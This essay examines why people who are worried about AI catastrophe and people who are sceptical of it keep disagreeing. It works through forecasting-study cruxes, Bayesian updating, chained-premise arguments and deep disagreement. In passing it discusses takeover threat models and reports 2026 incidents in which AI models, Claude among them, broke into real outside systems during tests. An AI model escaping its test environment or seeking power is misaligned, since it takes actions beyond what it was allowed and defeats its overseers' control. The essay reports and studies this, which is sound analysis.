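The organisers may have missed some stronger cruxes, but the rule about consistent beliefs tightly limits how strong any crux can be. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise her estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to one that would raise it to 20%. If she thought either event was more likely than that, her current estimate would have to be above 0.1%.

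During the study, one sceptic was asked to guess whether events of the next seven years would change their forecast. They said there was perhaps a 50% chance, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their current forecast must be too low, and multiplied it by ten.

If a crux were nearly perfect, a yes would bring both groups to the same high credence, and a no would bring both close to zero. Each group's starting credence would then be roughly its probability of a yes multiplied by that shared high credence. Since the concerned group started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, the concerned group would have to think a yes 250 times as likely as the sceptics did. For example, if the shared credence after a yes were 50%, the concerned group would have to give a yes a 50% chance and the sceptics 0.2%.

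Two groups could disagree that strongly about an event due by 2030, but these two didn't. Their medians on dangerous abilities differed by a factor of 25, and they were also far from agreeing on what a yes answer would show. The Forecasting Research Institute says that people with a very strong crux would already disagree less. That isn't logically necessary, but it is plausible, because such people would have had every reason to investigate that question and share their findings.

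The groups disagreed more sharply about a question with a later deadline, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned participants' answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 11.2%. But learning the answer would probably push the groups further apart. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make them more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. Vincent, in the concerned group, would go up to a risk estimate of 60%, because AI that can transform the economy has a lot in common with AI that can destroy the world. Stella, in the same group, would go down to 1%, because the question counted only production under human control, so growth that fast would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems.

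### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also surveyed both groups about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, a thousand years. The outcomes were extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and a world in which people in the typical country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median probability that at least one would happen was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

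| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(Medians of separate questions needn't add up to 100%, and the sceptics' don't.)

This makes the sceptics look much less relaxed than their 0.1% estimate does. Several objected to being called sceptics of the risk, and one said that even a 1% risk is high.

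But the agreement is partly due to adding different outcomes together. Nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6% before 2100 came from misery and large population losses. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction, caused by human misuse of AI, intentionally by an AI, or by accident, add up to less than 0.1%. The concerned group's median for extinction caused intentionally by an AI was 12% on its own. The survey didn't break down the later centuries, so nobody can tell how much of the sceptics' later probability is for extinction.

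The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains some of the gap. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Those odds differ by a factor of about 47, which is much smaller than the earlier 333 but still large.

In the survey, participants also estimated when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

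The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so the organisers wanted to know why it would then take another 350 years. They read the sceptics' reasons and held calls with three of the sceptics. Some expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still needed people, as had happened with self-driving cars. Others thought that machines would learn to think long before they could handle the physical world well, or that people would choose not to use them. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that someone would build such AI this century but it would not be widely used, while the concerned group's median was 4%. Two sceptics thought there was a limit to how much AI could gain from reading text.

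So the disagreement is partly about timelines and partly about goals. The sceptics agreed that an AI could have goals that lead it to kill everyone, but saw no good reason to think such goals much more likely than all the others. The organisers also saw signs of disagreements that go beyond AI throughout the written exchanges, such as how far to trust a long theoretical argument, but did not measure them in detail.

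### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, but AI has already done what one of them asked about, which was to solve a problem from a list. The list was made up of the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers, and the unsolved problems among those set by the mathematician David Hilbert in 1900 and the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in 88 hours, with a proof that a computer has checked. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. The sceptics, though less worried about AI, had given this a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 10%. By their own forecasts, it should barely change either group's view of the risk.

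The question about dangerous abilities is closer to a yes than it was in 2023. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins by their models. In 2023 Zoe, a concerned participant, had thought a yes unlikely, partly because an escaping AI might have to hack into other computers and run on them, which seemed "quite hard". Ume had doubted that anyone would test such abilities in an open enough environment. In the Anthropic cases, the testers created such an environment by accident. They had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake connected the models to the internet.

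These incidents don't settle the question. Breaking into a computer is one way to gather resources, but evaluators would also have to conclude that a model can make working copies of itself and survive attempts to switch it off. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, which is relevant to whether a model could survive such attempts.

The incidents are also relevant to one of the more informative questions for the sceptics, which was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. Hacking counted as power-seeking if the AI did it on its own initiative, and it is debatable whether a model that hacks during a hacking test meets that condition. Its developers would also have to try to disable or destroy it for the answer to be yes.

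On regulation, the sceptics' forecast looks better so far. They gave a 10% chance that the US government would require testing before release by 2030, while the concerned group gave 80%. In early December 2026 the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. That could still change, since four years remain and one of the proposals would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.

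## How can two people understand the same argument and weigh it differently?

By the end of the 2023 study, most participants could state the other side's case, but it had hardly changed their views. Stubbornness may explain some of this, but two people can also follow the rules of probability exactly, understand an argument equally well, and still be right to give it different weights.

We can treat an argument as evidence, with a likelihood ratio that depends partly on how often people make equally good arguments for false conclusions. Suppose Ruth and Martin both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. They read the same essay arguing that one is coming, and neither can find a flaw. Both think that if the conclusion is true, there was a 90% chance that somebody would write an essay this good. If it's false, Ruth thinks the chance was 30%, while Martin thinks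 it was 75%, because he has watched clever people make excellent cases for things that never happened.

Ruth's new odds = 1/9 × 0.90/0.30 = 3/9, a credence of 25%

Martin's new odds = 1/9 × 0.90/0.75 = 1.2/9, a credence of about 12%

Martin knows the essay as well as Ruth does, so explaining it to him again won't help. She would have to talk to him about how often arguments of this kind have turned out to be right, which is a question more about history than about AI.

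### When the same evidence drives people apart

Ruth and Martin moved in the same direction. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two careful reasoners can move in opposite directions. In its simplest example, Smith and Jones have left an unfinished chess game in the staff lounge. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

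Jern and colleagues then reconsider a famous experiment from 1979, in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies. One study found that the death penalty deters crime, and the other that it doesn't. Both groups came away more convinced of their original views on deterrence. Psychologists have often cited this as a clear case of irrationality.

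Suppose, though, that a study's result depends both on whether the death penalty deters crime and on what most experts believe, since researchers tend to find what they expect. Alice and Bob agree on how likely a study is to find deterrence for each combination of the two.

| | Most experts believe it deters | Most experts believe it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It does deter | 90% | 50% |
| It doesn't deter | 50% | 10% |

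Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob is only 20% sure that it does, but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. So each expects to disagree with the experts.

They now read one study on each side. If the experts are right, such a split is unlikely, with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the experts are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The split therefore suggests that the experts are wrong, and Alice believes the experts are on Bob's side. For her, the probability of the split is

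if it deters: 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.218

if it doesn't: 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122

The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, which takes her from 80% to 88%. Bob's is the same size in the opposite direction and takes him from 20% to 12%. They read the same two studies, agreed about how studies work and made no mistakes, yet the gap between them grew from 60 percentage points to about 75.

This can happen only if something besides the truth of the claim affects the evidence, and the two people disagree about that other thing. When Jern and colleagues filled in networks of this kind with random probabilities, the two reasoners' beliefs moved apart in about 5% to 12% of trials. They claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment can't rule out the possibility that the people in it reasoned like Alice and Bob.

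Their own experiment gives the idea modest support. They asked 417 people to diagnose an imaginary patient and then showed them two conflicting test results. In one version, by the rules of probability, people should have become surer of their first diagnosis. After a reminder that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% did so, which is less than half but more than the 22% who did so in a version where the results should have made no difference.

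The case closest to AI is a 1991 study in which Plous had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. The supporters became more confident that nuclear power is safe, and the opponents more confident that it isn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that the supporters expected breakdowns and looked at whether the plant coped, while the opponents thought a safe plant wouldn't break down at all. People could easily split the same way over the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems during tests. A sceptic may notice that the companies found the problem and no disaster followed, while a concerned person may notice that the models got out when nobody meant them to.

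Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out a limit on explanations like these. By the rule behind the 2023 study's calculations, your credence now is the average of those you might have later, so you can't know in advance which way new evidence will move you. Alice obeys this rule. Two studies against deterrence would have taken her down to about 54%, and two in favour would have taken her up to 96%. Weighted by how likely she thought each result was, the possible answers average exactly 80%. A sceptic who already knows that the next essay will leave her more sceptical is breaking the rule. (Dorst thinks that people can often foresee such shifts and still be rational, and so rejects the rule.)

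### The discount on long arguments

Many sceptics in 2023 distrusted long chains of theory, and simple arithmetic gives them some support. If an argument has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they are all true is only

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, set out the case for concern as a chain of six premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to rate each premise. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compares their answers with his own.

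| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can afford to build AI that plans and acts with great skill | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
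| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were *more* worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They disagreed with him about what happens once people have built unsafe systems, and about the last premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a matter of ethics. If they had agreed with him about that premise alone, their overall estimate would have more than doubled. Carlsmith concluded that much of the dispute is about how much weight each consideration deserves, and that this is harder to argue about than which considerations matter.

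Some of the concerned reviewers objected to the chain of steps itself. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report clear and well reasoned, but its 5% risk estimate "much too low". *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that splitting the risk into steps may lower everybody's estimates. The reviewer would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, which makes the good outcome the one that requires many things to happen.

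Yudkowsky gives the fullest version of the complaint in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so put his chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. When Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump's earlier wins had shown that he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

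Yudkowsky's main point is that each probability has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and people find it hard to imagine how much that would change their minds. Suppose you don't know whether the steps of a six-step argument are generally easy, at 95% each, or generally hard, at 65% each, and think the two equally likely. Any single step looks 80% likely, but the whole chain comes to

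(0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) / 2 ≈ 41%

That is well above 26%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

There may also be more than one route to catastrophe. If a second, unrelated six-step route also had a 26% chance, the chance that at least one would lead to catastrophe would be about 46%. Yudkowsky adds that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who cautiously says 90% for each of six steps that deserve 99% ends up with 53% for all six together, instead of 94%.

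Several readers objected to calling this a fallacy. One recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project had routinely broken questions into stages, with good results. Others thought the name makes it too easy to dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it. They have a point, since multiplying is correct if each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened. TFD describes the opposite mistake in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone who lists many routes to disaster and slightly overestimates each can make almost anything look likely. Ten separate routes at 5% add up to 50%, but if the right figure for each is 1%, the total should be 10%.

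A recent exchange shows how hard it is to settle who is making which mistake. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, breaks their argument into five stages. The review gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that no near miss leads people to shut the AI down, and an 80% chance that the AI is able to defeat humanity. These multiply to 2.6%.

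Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accused the reviewer of the fallacy Yudkowsky described. The reviewer had already said that each figure assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also err by forgetting to multiply. Harms replied that someone can know the rule and still not adjust the later figures enough. He also listed routes that the five stages leave out, such as one rogue system in a world of mostly safe ones. (The reviewer counts deliberate misuse separately, at about 8%.) To show how much the choice of steps affects the result, Harms imagined someone who divides the next century into years and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, which implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

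So whoever draws up the list can tilt the result in their own favour. In 2023 each camp had discounted the other's story because it was long. A forecaster can at least check for this by also estimating the final outcome directly, and Carlsmith's survey asked the superforecasters whether their two estimates differed.

### Arguments people already know

A sound reasoner should count each argument only once, so hearing a familiar one again has a likelihood ratio of 1.

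The forum post *Why We Disagree* describes an imaginary reader called Bob who has spent five minutes thinking about existential risk. Alice spends five hours writing down her views. Bob has heard some of her arguments before and can think of replies to the new ones, so his opinion doesn't change. He posts one objection, they argue about it for days, and he finally admits she is right. But he still has all his other reasons, so his view of the overall risk barely changes.

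Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, partly because of eight independent considerations that each halve the odds. If an opponent completely refutes one of them, the sceptic's odds double from 1:999 to 2:999, which raises the probability to only about 0.2%.

Many other people find Alice's post very convincing, including Carl, who had never thought about the subject. *Why We Disagree* calls what happened to him "education", because Alice and Carl had no disagreement to resolve. This may be why readers of the 2021 conversations seem to have changed their views more than the specialists who took part. It also means that an essay's success with newcomers is poor evidence that it answers people who had already rejected its conclusion.

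However, the post is rather generous to Bob. The rule about counting an argument once assumes that he weighed it properly the first time, but he spent only five minutes on the whole subject. People often miss what follows from their own beliefs, so a patient opponent could still show Bob something new in an argument he thinks he knows.

### What a coin can show about trust

Another person's opinion is also evidence, and its weight depends on how much you trust their judgement. Yudkowsky used a coin to explain this in December 2008, near the end of his debate with Hanson.

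Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and Anna and Ben each come across different clues about how it landed. Anna tells Ben that she thinks there is an 80% chance of heads. The odds started out even, so her clues must favour heads by 4 to 1. Ben thinks about this and replies that he now puts heads at 25%, which is odds of 1 to 3. If he has taken Anna's evidence fully into account, the likelihood ratio of his own clues, r, must satisfy

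4 × r = 1/3, so r = 1/12

Ben's clues favour tails by 12 to 1. Anna should now move to 25% herself, even if he never tells her what the clues were.

But perhaps Ben finds Anna a little overconfident and treats her evidence as only 2 to 1. In that case

2 × r = 1/3, so r = 1/6

If Anna knows he has done this, she should infer that his clues favour tails by only 6 to 1. She still trusts her own 4 to 1, so her new odds are 4 × 1/6 = 2/3, a credence of 40%. (Yudkowsky's post gives 57%, which doesn't follow from its own figures.) Ben stays at 25%. They agree about the strength of his evidence and disagree only about hers. If they find more clues and agree about what those show, both their odds will change by the same factor, so Anna's will stay twice Ben's.

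A factor of two is small, but such factors multiply. The two groups in the 2023 study ended up about 7.7 doublings apart, so eight discounts of this size, all in the same direction, would produce the whole gap. Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from distrust.

Hanson explains in *On Disagreement, Again* that theorems on agreement show ideal reasoners can't knowingly keep disagreeing if they start from the same expectations and take each other seriously. Anna and Ben don't meet these conditions because Ben thinks less of Anna's judgement than she does. Yudkowsky expected a real argument at this point to turn to which of them can better judge Anna's reliability, and to end in "psychoanalysis and noise". Anna knows her own mind from the inside, but she also has a motive to flatter herself. He warned that it is easy to decide that the other person is ignoring your arguments or trusts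 themselves too much, since creationists say the same about scientists.

### Numbers without reasons

Anna could learn so much from Ben's one number because they had a single question and an agreed starting point. Opinions about AI are much harder to use. Hanson spent years studying disagreement and used to blame it mainly on people's concern for status. In *Opacity Blocks Agreement*, he puts more of the blame on how hard it is to understand another person's thinking. As a professor, he struggles to understand the typical student essay, even though the student has listened to him all semester and is trying to be clear.

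Hanson grants that we can use a bare number when a decision depends on it directly. Someone who has to set an insurance premium tomorrow can average the estimates of everyone they respect. But we mostly want our opinions about AI to fit our other beliefs, and we can't tell from a bare number which of those to change. A superforecaster who hears that an expert puts catastrophe at 12% can't tell whether the expert expects faster progress, weaker governments or more dangerous machines. If she raises her own estimate anyway, she won't be able to connect the new figure to anything else she thinks.

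Superforecasters rated Carlsmith's premises and wrote reviews, but the reviews didn't move him much. He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers without arguments he found persuasive, and he wondered how much of what makes good forecasters accurate shows up in their written reasons. Their estimates were lower than his, and he did lower his confidence somewhat, because higher estimates would have made him more worried. But he said he had expected theirs to be lower, so he had less reason to change his mind.

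## Which unstated premises carried the disagreement, and can they be stated?

A forecast of 12% is hard to learn from without the beliefs behind it. Full arguments have a milder form of the same problem, because nearly all of them depend on *tacit premises*, which are assumptions that an argument needs but that the person making it doesn't state, and sometimes couldn't.

People leave many premises out because they seem obvious. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, the philosopher Robert Fogelin (2005) imagines a man who says he chose his route through town so that he could pick up the fish last. The man doesn't need to add that fresh fish is better than rotten fish. On the Lex Fridman podcast, Roman Yampolskiy compared keeping a superintelligence safe forever to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century. He didn't add that nobody has ever kept a complex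 program free of bugs indefinitely. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests stated over 90% of the facts and forecasts their arguments needed, but left out about a third of the causal claims and around 40% of the definitions and value judgements.

Other premises take work to put into words. During the 2023 study, a concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while Teshi and many others in the concerned group multiplied those of the steps to *survival*. With six steps at 80% each, the sceptics' method gives a 26% chance of extinction, and Teshi's gives 74%. Each method assumes a different default outcome, and the calculation can't show which assumption is right.

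Some disagreements rest on a skill or a habit of judgement and not on an unstated premise. The builder who disliked her brother's cellar may never be able to state her reason, because her judgement comes from a trained eye rather than an extra belief about cellars.

It is tempting to think that she could state it with enough patience. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows why this can't work for every step of reasoning. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a small piece of geometry:

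A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Z. So those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows, so Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still won't accept Z. It first wants Achilles to write down D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles has written a thousand and one steps in his notebook and has several million left.

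At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and adding another premise can't replace that step. Fogelin makes the related point that people can always repair an argument by adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", but this doesn't explain why the premises support the conclusion.

Something similar can happen when a sceptic grants that companies are building very powerful AI and don't know how to control its goals, yet remains unworried. Her opponent can add the premise that anyone who believes those things should be worried, but that premise wasn't missing from her reasoning. The cases differ because the Tortoise's premises guarantee the conclusion, which makes its refusal absurd, while premises about AI make a catastrophe at most probable. Carroll shows that some steps in an argument must stay unstated, but he doesn't show this of any particular step in the AI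 debate.

### What the exchanges brought out

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed from the first day about which past events count as precedents. In the opening post of their debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves its own tools in secret until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something as impressive as animal brains, human brains, farming or industry. But he added that this was the wrong list, because farming set too low a standard. A few days later he mentioned two earlier takeovers of the world, apparently the origin of life and the human brain, and said he was excluding farming and industry.

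Whether someone expects the gains from AI to spread or go to one winner depends largely on which past transitions they compare it to. Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form. The winners in farming and industry gained a much smaller lead, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Someone who includes those two transitions will therefore expect the gains to spread.

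Stating this helped, up to a point. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added a few, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. Hanson wasn't sure he understood that one, and didn't see why AIs would build on their own successes more than human teams do. So within five days they had found a specific disagreement.

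The same list included the question of whether minds are mostly design or mostly content. Hanson called this factor "lumpy design" and argued that the more quality depends on a few crucial choices, the further ahead the best competitor can get. Yudkowsky accepted this rule on 16 November, but Hanson did not identify the balance of architecture and content as the crux of their main dispute until 7 December. They had agreed on the general rule without noticing how differently they applied it to minds. Stating the difference showed them where they disagreed but did not bring them closer to agreement.

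An unstated definition caused much less trouble. Hanson had used "unfriendly" to describe any competitor that would dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be far more powerful than all others and still be friendly, if it didn't kill people or order them about. Hanson apologised and reworded his sentence.

In 2023 the concerned participants cited their own precedent, the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived, and expected something more intelligent than humans to go badly for us. Rosenberg and colleagues report several replies from sceptics. Blake asked who in their right mind would hunt down every last cockroach on Earth. Flint asked why an AI wouldn't settle for ruling us, or for some lopsided form of cooperation. Another sceptic wrote that a vastly superintelligent AI would *of course* take power, but expected it to have picked up fairly humane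 values from its human training data.

This last reply splits the premise into two claims, that a more intelligent species may take control and that it may wipe out the one it displaces. The second doesn't follow from the first. Stating the premise seems to have helped more here than anywhere else. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species went extinct after humans appeared. Another came to think that an AI might take over without killing everyone.

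Sceptics also tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Blake pointed out that people keep predicting the death of old technologies and underestimate how attached their users are. Ash argued that anything widely available by 2030 should already have a consumer market. Concerned participants replied that AI would change the world too radically for past rates to be much of a guide. Quentin, who argued the concerned side, still called the delay in fitting AI into the economy the sceptics' most interesting and helpful point. But none of the concerned participants who explained why they had lowered their forecasts mentioned it.

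The most widespread premise concerned how far to trust theory that goes beyond what has been observed. Hanson's rule against untested concepts was one version, and Ngo's demand for successful predictions was another. A reader commenting on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* called this attitude a conservative epistemology, meaning distrust of strong conclusions drawn from abstract argument when there is little relevant data. In 2023 Blake said that when theory hits reality, reality usually wins. Gus, another sceptic, distrusted thought experiments after discussing many of them at college, and doubted that the two sides would ever resolve this disagreement.

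Stating this premise did some good. If sceptics distrust theory, a demonstration should move them, and the question about whether evaluators would find dangerous abilities identified a possible one. But Wesley, a concerned participant, denied that the case for concern was a long theory. Wesley argued that people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, that they seem to be getting closer, and that they don't know how to control what it would want. Wesley didn't find this hard to understand or convoluted.

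### Arguing against precedent

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned rely on theory because they expect something unprecedented, which is a simpler explanation than temperament. Nobody has ever built an AI as capable as a person, no technology that could kill millions has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has run without people. A sceptic can cite this record as evidence, but anyone who expects the future to be different has to explain why, and the explanation will be a theory.

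Sceptics also theorised when they needed to. Kim suggested that AIs bent on their own survival would stop anyone from building deadlier ones, and Ash argued that violence has too many drawbacks to be an AI's simplest option. Nobody has observed AIs behaving in either way. In the podcast interviews, the two sides likewise used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims and values on any given topic. Pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average, and Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length.

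If this explanation is right, the concerned group's liking for theory isn't a separate cause of the disagreement, but that doesn't make their theory any more likely to be true. Another reader replied that people earn no credit for defending a difficult position, as they might in a sporting contest, and that someone who wants the truth should usually avoid positions that are hard to argue for.

A third reader asked whether people concerned about AI risk trust long arguments on every subject or only on this one. If they trust them only on this one, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. If they trust them on every subject, they may be wrong, but they aren't necessarily biased. The institute has proposed testing whether the difference persists in other debates, and whether people who trust theory forecast better or worse.

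### Hard to communicate, or hard to expose

The premises people state may not be the ones that move them. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in "Is That Your True Rejection?", a post from the 2008 debate. People told him they wouldn't believe his ideas about AI because he had no PhD. He suspected that they had immediately rejected the ideas for sounding like science fiction or a doomsday cult, and had looked for a reason afterwards. Critics of the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines out of individual atoms, also told him to get a PhD and work out the technical details. Drexler spent six years doing both, and as far as Yudkowsky had heard, none of the critics changed their minds.

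The same post contained his warning that the sources of a lasting disagreement are usually hard to communicate or hard to expose. He gave nine examples:

- well-supported science or mathematics that few people know
- conclusions that lie many steps away from what the listener already believes
- intuitions that are hard to put into words, perhaps because they come from a mental picture
- attitudes absorbed from a profession
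- patterns that someone recognises from experience
- habits of thought
- an emotional commitment to one conclusion
- fear of having an old mistake proved
- deep self-deception, for the sake of pride or some other benefit

A good teacher could convey the items at the top. Those in the middle are skills and habits, and the last three aren't premises. Yudkowsky suggested it should be fair to ask someone whether their stated reason is the real one, or whether it comes from an intuition or from their training. He would leave the other person to examine the more embarrassing possibilities privately. One commenter warned that salespeople ask much the same question, and that customers tend to feel manipulated by it and may not know the answer anyway.

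The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit goes further in *Limits to Legibility* and argues that some of the main cruxes about alignment can't at present be put into an argument that others could check. Kulveit's model is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Part of it searches through sequences of moves, which anyone could inspect. But it also uses a neural network to estimate how promising a position is, and that estimate sums up an enormous number of games. Kulveit thinks human experts work in a similar way. Christiano and Yudkowsky have both thought about AI for many years, and their disagreements often trace back to what Kulveit calls taste, which affects how much weight each man gives an argument. A newcomer is like a beginner at Go listening to two grandmasters disagree about a position, except that Christiano and Yudkowsky can't settle their disagreement by playing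 each other.

On this view, demanding reasons can do harm. In one of Kulveit's examples, someone feels that a system for organising tasks won't suit a certain person. When asked why, they cite some research they saw on Twitter, and they give in when the questioner points out that the studies are weak. Their feeling had actually come from meeting about a hundred similar people on courses, so they abandoned a possibly good judgement because they had given a bad argument for it. More often, Kulveit suggests, people keep their conclusion even after losing the argument they gave for it. That would explain why looking for cruxes can fail to resolve a disagreement even when everyone is honest.

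The obvious objection is that a bias feels the same as a sound intuition to the person who has it. If Yudkowsky can't explain his sense that alignment is extremely hard, neither he nor anyone else can easily tell which it is. The same is true of a superforecaster's feeling that stories of doom never come true.

Kulveit's remedy is to say what trained the judgement and how often it has been right. This works well for Go, where players with poor taste lose games, but badly for AI catastrophe, which nobody has seen. People can build a record on related questions, such as how fast AI improves, but in the 2022 tournament accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk. So it seems reasonable to treat an expert's unexplained sense of the danger as some evidence, but much weaker than a grandmaster's sense of a Go position.

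### Is this a deep disagreement?

Fogelin had a more pessimistic view of disputes like this. In an ordinary argument, people share many beliefs and a way to settle disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples can look it up, and arguing further is pointless if one of them won't trust the record book. In a *deep disagreement*, the two sides lack that common background because their most basic assumptions conflict. Both can be careful, consistent and unbiased and still fail to resolve the dispute. Even an accusation of bias requires common ground, since the accused can fairly ask what facts he has ignored.

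Fogelin didn't think it would help to bring those assumptions into the open. In his example of abortion, someone who believes that a fertilised egg is a person may hold this as part of a whole religious tradition, so anyone who looks for the underlying premise finds a system of beliefs that support one another. The two sides can agree about every biological fact and still disagree about abortion.

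Parts of the AI dispute seem to be about whose judgment counts as evidence. In 2023 the median sceptic would have learned nothing about the risk from hearing that alignment researchers had changed their minds, though for the concerned group this was one of the most informative questions. Sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would change their minds, which mattered less than half as much to the concerned group.

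But the dispute doesn't seem to be about values, as the dispute over abortion largely is. Koçak and colleagues had language models compare 7,526 pairs of conflicting conclusions from the podcast about existential risk and look for the *root* disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers resolved all the others. If people disagreed about everything equally often, the two columns below would match.

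| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present and past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Many optimists argued either that AI will lack the drives evolution gave us because people design it, or that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon. Pessimists most often described a system whose goals have no place for humans. Koçak and colleagues sum this up as a dispute about whether AI's makers can foresee and control it. This is close to the split between "tool" and "agent" that Field found.

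Since speakers often leave their values unsaid, the method could have missed some conflicts. But it was designed to fill in unstated premises, and it found many more clashes of value when the same podcast turned to AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as real friendship. Koçak and colleagues also cite the 2023 study in support, but its organisers never examined participants' wider outlooks in detail. Values do matter to at least one premise, Carlsmith's last, which is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe.

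This rules out only one kind of deep disagreement. According to the philosopher Victoria Lavorerio, most recent theories trace deep disagreements to fundamental differences in how people form and judge beliefs, though she is sceptical of these theories. The quarrel over theory and precedent might be deep in this sense.

The answers about the next thousand years are the best evidence that sceptics didn't reject the whole style of reasoning behind the concerned case. If they had, they should have rejected it for every century. But they gave AI a 30% chance of causing some kind of disaster in that time, against the concerned group's 40%. They put much of that risk after 2200, and it is hard to get such a figure from precedent alone. Sceptics even gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would make life miserable by 2100. The two groups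 could evidently reason about the same dangers in the same terms. They remained far apart on extinction this century, though, so the survey can't rule out a deeper disagreement behind that gap.

Even a deep disagreement might have a rational resolution. Henderson's *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (2020) discusses the philosopher Richard Feldman's proposal that both sides should suspend judgement when neither can justify its basic assumptions to the other. They would then no longer disagree, though the question would still be open. Henderson objects that this is a weak form of resolution, because Fogelin was worried about people who have no common ground to argue from.

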